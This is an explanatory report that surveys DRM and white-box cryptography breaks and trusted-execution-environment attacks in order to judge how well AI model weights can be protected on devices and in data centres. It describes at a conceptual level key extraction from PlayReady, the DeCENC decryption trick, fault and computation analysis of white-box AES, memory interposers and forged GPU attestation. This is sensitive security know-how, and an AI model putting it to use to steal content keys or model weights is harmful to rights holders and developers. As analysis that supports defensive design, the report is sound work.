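Adam Gowdiak, who runs the Polish research laboratory Security Explorations, first attacked PlayReady through set-top boxes from the television company Canal+. When he reported this in 2022, Microsoft attributed the problem to the service's settings and another company's device. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft DRM Hack Could Allow Movie Downloads From Popular Streaming Services* reported in 2024 that he then spent nine months attacking PlayReady on Windows, on top of the six months he had spent on PlayReady in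 2022.

Gowdiak found two places to get a content key. For a short time during playback, Windows disguised the key only by combining it with a fixed 128-bit number. Anyone who knew the number could recover the key, and Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* found only one such number for Windows 10 and one for Windows 11. The second place was the white-box tables designed to conceal the key. These stay in memory for as long as the film plays, so he considered this attack more serious and thought Microsoft might need a completely new design to stop it.

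The services would not confirm that the extracted keys were real, so he checked them using the digital signature on each licence. The key for checking that signature arrives in the same encrypted package as the content key. The signature keys he extracted gave the right results for Canal+ Online, Netflix, HBO Max, Amazon Prime Video and Sky Showtime.

Resolution limits gave less protection on the PCs than on the Nexus 5. Security Explorations decrypted 1080p films from Canal+. Some of the PCs had secure hardware, but users could stop PlayReady from using it, and even then none of the services tested withheld the licence.

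Gowdiak also extracted the private keys that a Windows PC uses to identify itself to licence servers, PlayReady's equivalent of device keys. According to Security Explorations, neither Microsoft nor the services could detect such a theft. Microsoft told SecurityWeek that the problem affected "a subset of content" protected by software and that the company was working on it with partners. Amazon had seen no evidence of misuse on its service.

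Gowdiak at first refused to give Microsoft the details without a commercial agreement. He provided them for free in November 2024, published a technical document two weeks later and kept his tools private. The fixed number was still in Windows 10 after its final regular update in October 2025. The fault was therefore public for about a year and a half without a fix, although nobody else could have used it as easily.

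In June 2024 a Microsoft engineer accidentally attached a 771-megabyte file to a public bug report. In *Microsoft leak of PlayReady developer / Warbird libs* (2024), Security Explorations found that the file contained internal PlayReady code and could be used to build the Windows library without Warbird's encryption or obfuscation. Microsoft removed the post within twelve hours of hearing about it, but left the file available for another two weeks.

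### When revocation did not work

Microsoft issues and can revoke the certificates that PlayReady devices use to identify themselves. On 12 August 2024, two years after Gowdiak reported the Canal+ break, it revoked the certificate of the set-top box he had broken.

He had his attack working again in less than an hour. Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady WMRMECC256 Key / root key issue (attack #5)* (2024) explains that he replaced the box's identity with one from a Windows PC. Canal+'s server was meant for set-top boxes but accepted the PC because both devices' certificates traced back to the same Microsoft root key. He could have chosen from hundreds of millions of other Windows identities, and their certificates had no expiry date.

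An attacker may not need to steal a certificate. Security Explorations' *PlayReady Activation protocol issues (weak auth / fake client identities)* (2025) reported that Microsoft's activation service gave valid certificates to invented devices, apparently without limit. Revoking one of these certificates doesn't stop an attacker who can request another, and the invented name on it makes a leak much harder to trace.

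Developers could easily make the same mistake with model weights. A key server that releases them to any chip with a valid manufacturer's signature would accept many machines the developer has never heard of. Developers who deal with named partners can avoid this by listing the specific machines allowed to receive each model.

In July 2025, certificates for the hardware level, SL3000, leaked too, when an account called Widevineleak posted them on GitHub along with SL2000 certificates. SL3000 protects the highest-quality films, including 4K. According to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*, Microsoft had the SL3000 certificates removed, which confirmed that they were genuine, while the SL2000 ones stayed online. Red Hot Cyber noted that nobody knew where the leak had started. The certificates could have come from broken hardware, but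 a careless manufacturer or an insider could equally have leaked them, so the leak is weak evidence of how strong the chips are.

### DeCENC: using the module against itself

All these attacks targeted keys. In August 2024, Buchanan published DeCENC, an attack that leaves the key in the module and has the module decrypt the film for the attacker.

DeCENC exploits a flaw in MPEG-CENC, a file format that many DRM systems share. The format encrypts video without authenticating it, so the module cannot check whether somebody has altered the file. It also leaves the list of bytes to decrypt unencrypted. An attacker can therefore move encrypted data from a film into a new file, and the module will decrypt it there with the correct key.

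The attacker still has to get the decrypted data out. Working backwards from the decoder's pictures to the exact compressed data is practically impossible, but the two most common video formats have a little-used option for storing small blocks of the picture uncompressed. The decoder copies the brightness values in these blocks straight to the screen. If the attacker puts encrypted film data in the blocks, the screen shows what looks like random grey noise, and the brightness of each pixel gives one byte of decrypted data. A program can record this noise from the screen and put the bytes back where they belong in the original file, producing a perfect copy.

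Buchanan demonstrated this on a small 144p test video, using a simple scheme that browsers support alongside real DRM. He did not name any commercial system as vulnerable, and he did not try to recover the sound. Vendors may be able to block the attack with their own checks, but he expected attackers to find ways around them. The lasting remedy is to add authentication to the format, which he thought would take a long time to reach users.

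Licences may have a related weakness. Delaune and colleagues used software that searches a protocol for logical flaws, and found that a dishonest user could attach any terms they liked to a Widevine licence and so watch without limit. The attack works only if the module leaves out an extra check, and the researchers thought this omission plausible. They contacted Widevine in March 2024 and had no reply when they published.

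A model file would be vulnerable if it encrypted the weights but left the description of the network open to changes. An attacker could rearrange the layers so that the network outputs its own weights, which the TEE would have decrypted. A developer can prevent this by signing the whole package, including the software that runs the model, and having the loader reject anything altered.

### What the services still got for their money

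Software DRM has been broken repeatedly, but services still use it, partly because they can limit what an attacker gains from each break. On the Nexus 5, services used a separate key for each resolution and withheld the higher resolutions. Resolution limits worked less well on PCs. Patat and colleagues mention a public project that got high-definition Netflix on Widevine L3 simply by changing the list of formats the browser requested. Even 4K films did not stay protected for long. TorrentFreak (2022) reported that the film studios' trade association had asked GitHub to remove scripts with names such as "Netflix-4K-Script".

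The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to put a small model on phones and keep the large one in better-protected data centres. A thief who copies the small model doesn't get the large one, so this gives more protection than lowering a film's resolution, which still lets a thief copy the whole film.

Revocation has also become routine. Axinom's *DRM Announcements*, notices from a company that runs licence servers, shows that Widevine revokes individual devices every day and whole series of devices once a month. Browsers on PCs are harder to revoke individually, because all copies of a module for one type of computer share an identity. Google therefore replaces the modules and cuts off all the old ones at once. It set cutoff dates in December 2022, October 2024, April 2025 and January 2026.

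In 2022 the old browser modules were revoked six weeks after Chrome began distributing the new one. In the three later rounds the gap was eleven or twelve weeks, close to the ninety days that AACS LA allowed for software disc players. An attacker with a stolen browser key therefore gets about as much time as one with a stolen disc player key did. The difference is that most browsers update themselves, so honest customers hardly notice the revocation. Services can still override a revocation, and Axinom told those with customers on Windows 7 or 8 that they would have to do so, at their own risk.

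Revoking a device does not affect content keys that have already leaked. Services could reduce the damage by re-encrypting films under new keys, but they seem not to. Security Explorations received the same key for one Canal+ film in March and May 2024, although the licence lasted only a month. Several live channels with eight-hour licences kept the same keys for at least seventeen days, whereas satellite operators change keys about every ten seconds.

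Services can also suspend customers' accounts, since even a thief with a device key needs an account. TorrentFreak reported that Amazon suspended accounts that had used the leaked PlayReady certificates. Pirates can open new accounts, but they have to do so again after each suspension.

The effort needed for a first break varies widely, and not every thief has to repeat it. Buchanan broke Widevine L3 in a few evenings, while Gowdiak took nine months to break PlayReady on Windows. These were different people working on different products, so the gap doesn't show that software protection is getting stronger.

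Buchanan infers from the perfect copies of streamed films online that pirates have largely solved DRM but keep many of their methods secret. This secrecy helps them avoid revocation, as it did for SlySoft with its disc keys. Pirates who want their methods to last therefore cannot share them widely, which is probably the main benefit to the services of being able to refuse a request.

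## Can a key be hidden inside software that the attacker can read?

Widevine L3 hides its keys with white-box cryptography, and Buchanan defeated it in a few evenings. That might only mean Google's version was poor. Cryptographers have been trying to build stronger versions since 2002, at first by publishing designs for others to attack and later by holding open contests. Theorists have separately studied whether any program can hide a key from someone who has the code.

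### Working the key into tables

An ordinary program for AES, the standard modern cipher, keeps the key in memory as a number and combines it with the data. Chow and colleagues proposed a program built as a network of lookup tables, each listing its output for every possible input. The designer calculates the entries in advance using the key, so the program doesn't need to store the key as a separate number.

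A toy cipher that encrypts a single digit from 0 to 3 in two steps shows how this works. Each step adds a secret digit, wrapping from 3 back to 0, and then swaps the result for another digit under a public rule: 0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1. Suppose the secret digits are 3 and 1, which together make a four-bit key. If the input is 1, the first step adds 3 to get 0, which the rule changes to 2. The second step adds 1 to get 3, which the rule changes to 1.

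The designer can replace the two steps with two tables, T₁ and T₂, but this alone hides nothing from an attacker who knows the public rule. T₁ turns 0 into 1, and the rule produces 1 only from 3, so the first secret digit must be 3.

The designer therefore picks a random relabelling of the four digits, f. The new first table applies f to its outputs, and the new second table undoes f before doing its own work:

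T₁′(x) = f(T₁(x)) and T₂′(x) = T₂(f⁻¹(x))

When the program uses one table after the other, f and f⁻¹ cancel.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁, plain | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| T₂, plain | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Relabelling f | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| T₁′, scrambled | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| T₂′, scrambled | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

An input of 1 now becomes 3 and then 1. The final answer is the same as before, but the true intermediate value, 2, never appears in memory. The scrambled first table on its own is also consistent with every possible secret digit, because for each digit some relabelling would have produced the same table. Someone who has both tables can still find the key by trying all 16 possibilities, but AES has at least 2^128 possible keys.

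AES processes 16 bytes at a time, in ten rounds when the key is 128 bits long. A round combines each byte with a byte of key material using XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The round then replaces each result with another byte under a public rule and mixes the bytes in groups of four. In Chow's design, as described in slides by Zeyad, Maghrebi and colleagues (2019), one table takes a single byte, does the key step and the replacement, and gives that byte's contribution to four output bytes. XORing the contributions from four such tables produces the group's four mixed bytes.

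Chow and colleagues put those XORs into tables as well, since the program would otherwise have to unscramble the values before combining them. They scrambled most values four bits at a time to save space, a choice that later proved to be a weakness. An XOR table for two four-bit values has 256 entries, whereas one for two bytes would have 65,536.

### The attack of 2004

Each scrambled table is safe on its own, but an attacker has all of them. In 2004 Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi recovered the AES key from Chow's design by studying the tables in groups.

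They took the tables that together carry out a quarter of a round, with four scrambled bytes going in and four coming out. Suppose the attacker looks at one output byte, fixes two of the inputs and runs through all 256 values of a third. This gives a list of outputs. Changing the fourth input gives a different list. Underneath the scrambling, the two lists differ in a very simple way, because the fourth input only XORs some constant into the true result. By comparing lists, the attacker obtains 256 functions of the form

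Q(Q⁻¹(y) ⊕ c)

where Q is the unknown scrambling of the output, ⊕ means XOR and c is a different constant for each function.

The attacker does not know which constant belongs to which function. But XORing with one constant and then another is the same as XORing once with a third, and relabelling the functions does not change this pattern. By working out which functions combine to make which others, the attacker can reconstruct most of Q. The remaining scrambling is affine, a much weaker kind that only XORs bits together and flips some of them. The attacker can remove that too, using the public parts of AES (its swap rule and its mixing step), and can then find the key by repeating the work on neighbouring rounds. The whole attack takes about 2^30 (a billion) steps, which is very little work for a PC.

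Other designers changed the tables or the scrambling, and cryptanalysts broke those versions too. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) reports that some designs were broken shortly after publication and others years later.

These algebraic attacks required the attacker to know the design, so companies built their own white-box programs and kept the designs secret. Goubin and colleagues accept that secrecy can make such a program hard to break in practice, even if it would not withstand a well-informed attacker.

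### Attacks that need little understanding of the code

Secrecy became much less useful in 2016, when Joppe Bos, Charles Hubain, Wil Michiels and Philippe Teuwen published differential computation analysis. They adapted it from attacks on smartcards, in which the attacker measures a chip's power use and looks for statistical traces of the key. With software, the attacker can instead record the values that the program reads and writes, without any noise.

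The attacker runs the program many times on different inputs and saves these recordings. The attacker then guesses one byte of the key, uses the guess and the known inputs to predict what some intermediate bit of ordinary AES would have been in each run, and checks whether the value at any position in the recordings rises and falls with the prediction. The right guess usually gives the strongest match. Each of the 16 key bytes has 256 possible values, which makes 4,096 guesses in all, and the attacker never has to find out what the code is doing at the matching position.

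Scrambling often fails to prevent such a match because the scrambled value still resembles the true one. In the toy cipher, f sends 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 1, 3 and 0. In binary, the left bit of the scrambled value is always the opposite of the right bit of the true value. The toy is too small for this to identify the key, because wrong guesses match other bits just as well. In Chow's AES, the swap rule works on eight bits and the scrambling on only four, so wrong guesses usually match much less well than the right one.

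Scrambling whole bytes can defeat the basic attack. The French security company Quarkslab reports that the scrambling protected NSC2013, a 2013 challenge program. It did not protect a variant of the program against differential fault analysis, which Buchanan and Custodio Romero also used on Widevine L3.

In a fault attack, the attacker runs the program twice on the same input and disturbs the second run, for example by altering a byte in one of the tables. Near the end of AES, an error in one byte of the data spreads to exactly four bytes of the output. How those four bytes change depends partly on the last round's key, so only a few values of the key fit the change the attacker sees. A second error affecting the same four bytes usually leaves only one possible value. Eight useful errors reveal the whole last-round key, and if AES is using a 128-bit key, the attacker can calculate that original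 key from it.

Errors are difficult to induce in a modern smartcard, which may destroy itself if it detects the attempt, but easy to induce in a program. An attacker can therefore introduce errors into the program at random and keep the results that show the right pattern. Quarkslab broke the NSC2013 variant this way in 5.3 seconds on a laptop. Breaking an open-source version of Chow's design took five minutes without narrowing the search, and a few seconds once Quarkslab knew where to introduce the errors. One other design resisted, but Quarkslab could not tell whether the design was strong or the programming language had just made the program messy. Cryptanalysts had already broken that design algebraically.

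Fault attacks need an output that is not scrambled. The original NSC2013 program scrambled its final output, and Quarkslab attacked a version without this protection. In a real app, however, another component has to unscramble the output before it can be used, and the attacker can collect the unscrambled output there.

Designers can also make a program calculate everything twice and stop if the answers differ. But the attacker can edit the program, including the comparison.

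### Four public contests

Published attacks reveal little about secret commercial designs, and in 2017 a group of researchers started a contest called WhibOx to test such designs in the open. Designers submitted the source code of a program containing a key of their choice, and anyone could download it and try to extract the key. Both sides could stay anonymous and keep their methods secret. An entry's score grew with the square of the time it remained unbroken.

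In the 2017 contest, designers had to implement AES with a 128-bit key. The program could take up to 20 megabytes and run for an average of one second. Attackers broke all 94 entries, and only 13 lasted more than a day.

The total of 94 somewhat overstates the attackers' success. Alpírez Bock and Treff (*Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge*) later tested all the entries and found that 37 were ordinary AES programs with no white-box protection. Fully automated differential computation analysis broke those and 13 more. Automated fault analysis broke another 14, so attacks that required no study of the code broke 64 of the 94. Teuwen (2019), one of the inventors of differential computation analysis, had set up a program to watch the contest website and attack new entries as they arrived. He was "genuinely surprised" by how many were so easy to break.

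The strongest entry lasted 28 days. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg had protected it with masking, a method borrowed from smartcards. Masking splits each sensitive bit x into several shares that look random separately and give x only when XORed together:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

On a smartcard, every extra share makes the attack much harder, because the attacker's measurements are noisy and the errors multiply. Recordings of software have no noise. If the key guess is right, some fixed set of recorded bits XORs to the predicted value in every run. The attacker can search for that set by solving linear equations, which is routine for a computer, and adding shares doesn't make the search slower. Goubin, Rivain, Wang and Pascal Paillier broke the entry this way after a great deal of work to understand its code. As far as they knew, nobody else had broken it.

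For the 2019 contest, Biryukov and Udovenko added a second kind of masking, x = ab ⊕ c, which linear equations cannot capture. This masking would have been weak on its own because a and b are both 1 only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of runs c equals x, and an attacker can detect that correlation with ordinary statistics. They therefore combined both kinds of masking, shuffled the order of the operations and obfuscated the result.

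Three of the 27 entries were still unbroken when the contest closed, according to slides by WhibOx (2019), and all three were theirs. Attackers broke them within days or weeks of the deadline. Alpírez Bock and Treff report that they lasted 51, 50 and 30 days. Goubin and colleagues then published a method that broke all three. It traces which values in the program feed into which others to find the shares that belong together without trying every combination. Surviving the contest was also easier than it sounds, because an entry submitted on the last permitted day had to remain unbroken for only about three weeks.

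The 2021 contest switched to ECDSA, a method for signing messages. To sign a message, the program needs a private key d and a secret number k, which must be different each time. The signature consists of r, which the program calculates from k, and

s = k⁻¹(e + rd) mod n

where e is a digest of the message and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this equation to find d.

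A signing program normally chooses k at random, but a white-box program can't rely on this because the attacker controls the machine and can make its random number generator return the same value every time. The 2021 rules therefore required the program to calculate k from the message, which is hard to do well. If two different messages give the same k, their signatures are enough to reveal the private key. Signing the same message the same way every time also makes fault attacks easy, because the attacker can disturb the program while it signs and compare the faulty signature with a correct one that used the same k.

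Attackers broke all 97 entries, and the most durable lasted 35 hours. In *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022) report that one team's automated fault attacks broke 75% of the entries, and its attacks exploiting repeated values of k broke 60%. Again, many entries were hardly serious, since 30 handled the private key or k openly. But fault attacks still broke 69% of the other 67. The winning designers, who co-wrote the paper, write that their own programs are easy to break for anyone who knows the design and has worked through the code.

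In 2024 the contest returned to ECDSA and also allowed programs that can produce different signatures for the same message. Attackers broke all 47 entries, and the best survived for almost five days. The two leading design teams each broke the other's best program, according to the final scoreboard (WhibOx, 2024). One team came from the security company IDEMIA and the other mostly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

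| Contest | Algorithm | Entries | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Almost 5 days |

The best result improved from the first to the second contest for each algorithm. ECDSA is harder to protect, and Barbu and colleagues note that researchers had published very little on how to protect it, so the drop between 2019 and 2021 doesn't mean that designers got worse.

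These results probably understate the strength of commercial white-box programs in some respects. Contestants had to submit source code, whereas a company ships only machine code and can add other defences. A company can also scramble the program's inputs and outputs, which the contest didn't allow because every entry had to compute the standard algorithm. On the other hand, the top prize for an attacker in 2024 was $600, and a pirate may have far more at stake and no deadline.

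The contests also allowed an AES entry to take up to a second to process each 16-byte block. At that rate, decrypting a 4-gigabyte model would take about eight years. A product could use a program this slow only to unlock a content key, which it would then have to give to a faster program that doesn't hide the key.

Some companies have lowered their aims accordingly. In *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates*, Treff (2019) writes that in practice the industry considers software "secure" if it isn't broken within some number of days and a new version is ready before the old one fails. Alpírez Bock and Treff add that the new version should use a different design, because otherwise an attacker who has automated the first break may only have to run it again.

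### What the theory rules out

Every published white-box version of AES has been broken. A secure version may be impossible, or nobody may have found the right design. The best-known theorem on the subject doesn't settle which.

Virtual black-box obfuscation is a very strong form of obfuscation. *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (Saxena and Wyseur, 2008) describes its requirement that anything someone can work out from the obfuscated program, they could also have worked out by sending inputs to the original and looking at the outputs. Having the code would then be no help. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this requirement for every program.

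They did it by constructing programs that nobody can obfuscate. Imagine a program containing a password, a reply and a secret. Given the password, it returns the reply. Given another program, it runs that program on the password and reveals the secret if the correct reply comes back. Someone who can only send inputs has practically no chance of hitting on the password, so they never learn the reply and cannot write a program that produces it. Someone who has the code can simply give the program a copy of itself. Obfuscation doesn't help, because any copy that still works will return the correct reply. (The full proof needs some extra machinery so that a program can take in something as large as itself.)

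Such a program is contrived, and AES doesn't behave like it. The theorem rules out a universal obfuscator but leaves open whether someone could hide the key of a particular cipher. There are positive results for some simple functions. For example, Saxena and Wyseur cite several methods for obfuscating a password check so that reading the code doesn't reveal the password.

They also prove a negative result about any program that an outsider cannot approximately reconstruct by querying it. For every such program, there is some security scheme that is safe while attackers can only query the program but unsafe once they have an obfuscated copy, whichever obfuscator the designer chose. The schemes in the proof are artificial, but the result means that a designer cannot prove a white-box program secure once and then use it anywhere, and needs a separate argument for each use.

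Programs that an outsider can reconstruct from their outputs are easier to deal with in this theory, but only because hiding their code would not keep anything secret.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, such as one that adds 1 twice and one that adds 2 and then 0, nobody should be able to tell in any reasonable time which of them an obfuscated program came from.

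Indistinguishability obfuscation will hide the key in an AES program if any version of that program can hide it. Suppose such a version exists. A developer could take an ordinary AES program, pad it to the same size and obfuscate it. The result would be indistinguishable from an obfuscated copy of the version that hides its key, so it would hide the key too, even if the developer had never seen that version. If no such version exists, indistinguishability obfuscation can't hide the key either.

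For years nobody knew whether this kind of obfuscation was possible either. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct it from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. Their construction is important to theorists but far too slow to use, so a company that wants to hide a key in software today still has to rely on methods that nobody can prove secure.

### Why a perfectly hidden key would not be enough

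Suppose somebody produced an AES decryption program that never reveals its key, and a developer put it in an app to unlock an encrypted model. An attacker could still copy the program, or wait for it to finish and take the decrypted model.

Alpirez Bock and colleagues warned about code lifting, in which an attacker copies the program. In the toy cipher, anyone with the two scrambled tables can encrypt as many digits as they like without learning that the secret digits are 3 and 1, so the tables work as a larger version of the key. Quarkslab puts the typical size of a white-box AES program at 1 to 4 megabytes, about the same as a photograph, so it isn't much harder to send to other people than a key.

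If the program hides a device key, anyone with a copy of the program can keep requesting content keys in the device's name until the developer revokes that key. Extracting the key would still help the attacker somewhat, because they could then use it in a fast program of their own and discard any watermark in the original.

The WhibOx contests did not measure resistance to code lifting. Every contestant could download the complete program, so copying it didn't count as a break. The 2019 contest also offered extra points for using an encryption program to decrypt messages without first finding its key, but every successful decryption came after somebody had extracted the key. This result offers little reassurance to a company selling films or models, because an attacker can decrypt them by running the company's own program.

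One defence is to make the decryption program useless if it is copied by itself. The developer scrambles the data before sending it, and the program's output is still scrambled. A different part of the app, ideally tied to the device's hardware, unscrambles it. Without that tie, the attacker can copy both parts. If a remote server does the unscrambling instead, the developer can refuse suspicious requests, but all the data has to travel to the server and back.

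Another defence is to use an incompressible program, meaning one that can't be made much smaller and still work. Cryptographers have designed ciphers with very large tables for this purpose, and several remain unbroken, unlike the white-box versions of AES. The size might deter someone who wants to share a film decryption program with thousands of people, but it would do less to deter a thief who already intends to copy many gigabytes of weights.

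White-box cryptography can protect a model file in storage, and may slow down an attacker who wants to open the file without running the app. It does not protect the weights from someone who runs the app and reads its memory, because the decrypted weights have to be there while the model runs.

To close this gap, a developer would have to hide the model's own arithmetic as well as the decryption. Chow's tables are a poor way to do this because they take up too much space. A table of the products of one 8-bit weight with every 8-bit input has 256 entries, so even at one byte per entry it takes up 256 times as much space as the weight. An 8-gigabyte model would grow to about 2 terabytes before the developer had scrambled anything. Most research on hiding weights therefore uses transformations that leave the model close to its original size.

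## Has secure hardware kept secrets better than software?

A white-box program fails because the attacker can read every table it uses. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this by decrypting data where the machine owner's programs cannot reach it. Such hardware has often taken longer to break than software, and one game console went unbroken for more than twelve years. But many chips that now protect AI models were not designed to resist an attacker who can open the case.

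### What the chip has to guarantee

A TEE reserves part of the computer's memory for protected code. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the processor blocks every other program from that region and, in many designs, also encrypts the data before sending it to the memory modules. On a server, the region can hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others.

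Remote attestation lets a film studio or AI developer tell a real TEE from a program that imitates one. The processor computes a measurement, a short digest of the software it has loaded, and signs it with an attestation key derived from a secret inside the chip. The manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate. The developer's server checks the measurement, signature and certificate before it releases the content key.

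Genkin and Garman write in *SGX.Fail*, a set of slides on attacks against Intel's first widely used TEE, that trust in the whole arrangement is "entirely based on the attestation key". Someone who extracts that key from a single chip can sign a false statement about any software. They can then run their own program on an ordinary computer and collect whatever the server sends, without breaking into the TEE that was supposed to receive it.

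### Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs

The first version of AACS, the encryption system for Blu-ray discs, lost its keys through software players. Its licensing body designed a second version for 4K discs, which went on sale in 2015. According to Batori's talk *Full AACSess*, given at a 2023 hacker congress, the licensing body kept the new specification secret and made manufacturers sign strict confidentiality agreements. On PCs, the second version relied on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's TEE, to protect the disc keys. CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play the discs on a computer, and it needed Windows 10 and an Intel processor with SGX.

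For years, almost nothing about the new version of AACS became public. The original was broken less than a year after its designers published it, so combining secrecy with hardware seems to have helped.

Meanwhile, researchers kept finding flaws in SGX. The Foreshadow attack exploits the way a processor saves time by starting later instructions before it has finished checking whether a program may read certain data. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but they leave traces in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can measure those traces to work out the data.

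Intel usually responded to such flaws with new microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor. Customers received the microcode through a BIOS update, which the computer's manufacturer had to prepare and the owner had to install. Genkin and Garman found that these updates appeared between 37 and 329 days after a flaw became public. Manufacturers were slow partly because a bad BIOS update can leave a computer unable to start. Some products never got the fix, according to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the research team's website at SGX.Fail.

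Attestation worked as Intel intended and showed which computers were out of date. CyberLink could have refused to serve them, but its PowerDVD software accepted them because customers already needed a particular kind of processor to play their discs, and many would not have known how to update a BIOS.

The SGX.Fail researchers ran PowerDVD on a computer that was vulnerable to Foreshadow and extracted the computer's attestation keys. These let them sign their own attestations, so they took CyberLink's protected code out of SGX and ran it where they could study it. When the code contacted the service that supplies AACS 2 keys, the service could not distinguish this copy from a genuine one and sent the keys. Batori, one of the researchers, later gave the first public demonstration of an Ultra HD disc playing on an unofficial system.

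A company stricter than CyberLink would have had trouble too. The same team attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its transactions private by storing one master key in the SGX region of every participating computer. The flaw they used became public on 9 August 2022, but Intel's attestation service was originally not due to treat unpatched machines as out of date until March 2023. The researchers bought an inexpensive PC, joined the network for less than a dollar and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction on the current chain.

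Genkin and Garman attribute the delay partly to Intel having a single attestation service for all its customers. Some needed to shut out vulnerable machines at once, while others needed months to update theirs. For the same reason, AACS LA gave ninety days' notice before blacklisting a player.

By April 2022, before the attack on Secret Network, Intel had dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th-generation Core chips. Intel told customers in a support article that PCs with these chips could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. People who had legally bought the discs could no longer play them after switching to one of these PCs. A developer who ties a model to one chip's security feature takes a similar risk, because the chip maker can drop the feature for reasons unrelated to the model.

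### Cheap circuit boards in expensive servers

On servers, Intel kept a version of SGX and added TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. These systems had to cover far more memory than on a home PC. *Poster*, a summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues of their attack TEE.fail, reports that the memory covered by SGX grew from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

To make SGX practical on servers, Intel weakened its memory encryption. On home PCs, SGX mixed a changing value into the encryption each time it wrote to memory, so the same data looked different every time. The server version is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Someone watching the memory can't read a value but can tell when the same value is written to that address again.

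Recording a computer's memory traffic can be enough to steal an attestation key. Chuang and colleagues built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record this traffic. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

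The program signs with ECDSA, as in the later WhibOx contests, so anyone who learns the secret number k used to make a signature can calculate the private key. To save time, the program first writes a table of precalculated values to memory. It then works through k a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose which entry to read. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the program writes the table. Each later read matches one of these entries, which reveals the next few bits of k.

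The researchers needed only one signature. The computer was fully up to date, so even a company that refused every unpatched machine, which CyberLink did not, would have accepted it. Intel indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption. On AMD's newest server chips, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the software that manages virtual machines.

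Other interposers change what the processor reads. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported on Battering RAM, a $50 device that works on an older type of memory and makes two addresses lead to the same memory location. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues did something similar on current servers in *DDRop* (September 2026), using $159 worth of parts.

Their device makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data remains and still decrypts correctly, because server TEEs do not check whether data is the latest version. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to stop trusted firmware from clearing a table that controls which memory a virtual machine can reach. The table kept entries they had planted, which gave their virtual machine access to any address. They then replaced the recorded measurement of that machine with that of legitimate software. Intel's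 firmware produced a valid attestation for it, so they did not need to steal a key.

The attacker must already control the server's software, but needs only one short visit to install the board. The rest of the attack happens in software.

Some attacks on AMD's chips don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root seed for attestation keys from EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another such attack. When an AMD server starts, a small security processor sets up the table that records who owns each page of memory. Mior diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the startup checks pass even though the protections are not in place. The attacker can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.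 The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also describes Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in AMD's protected virtual machines.

### What this means for AI accelerators

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA has extended TEEs to its GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the host computer must have an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. Each GPU has its own identity key fused into the chip. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks a statement from each chip, and the GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed.

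Chuang and colleagues bypassed NVIDIA's protection without extracting a GPU key. They forged the main processor's attestation and presented a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's check while running their workload without TEE protection. A key server that relied on the same evidence would send a model's content key to an ordinary program, much as the AACS 2 service sent disc keys to the researchers' copy of PowerDVD.

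The forged statement can come from any server chip of the right type, including one the attacker bought second-hand, so the weights can leak even if a partner's data centre is secure. One remedy is for the key server to accept only listed chips. Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign the unique identifier of its processor. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one identifier, so an attacker could not use a key stolen from an unlisted chip to impersonate a listed one. The check takes about five milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors.

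This works as long as the organisation guards its machines. If the partner hosting the weights is under suspicion, the list still keeps outsiders out, but it doesn't stop the partner's own technicians, who can reach the memory sockets. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and governments that compel access.

Attestation can also fail to show which machine will receive a secret. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. With all seven, an attacker could relay a genuine server's attestation, so that the other party verified that server but encrypted its data for a different machine.

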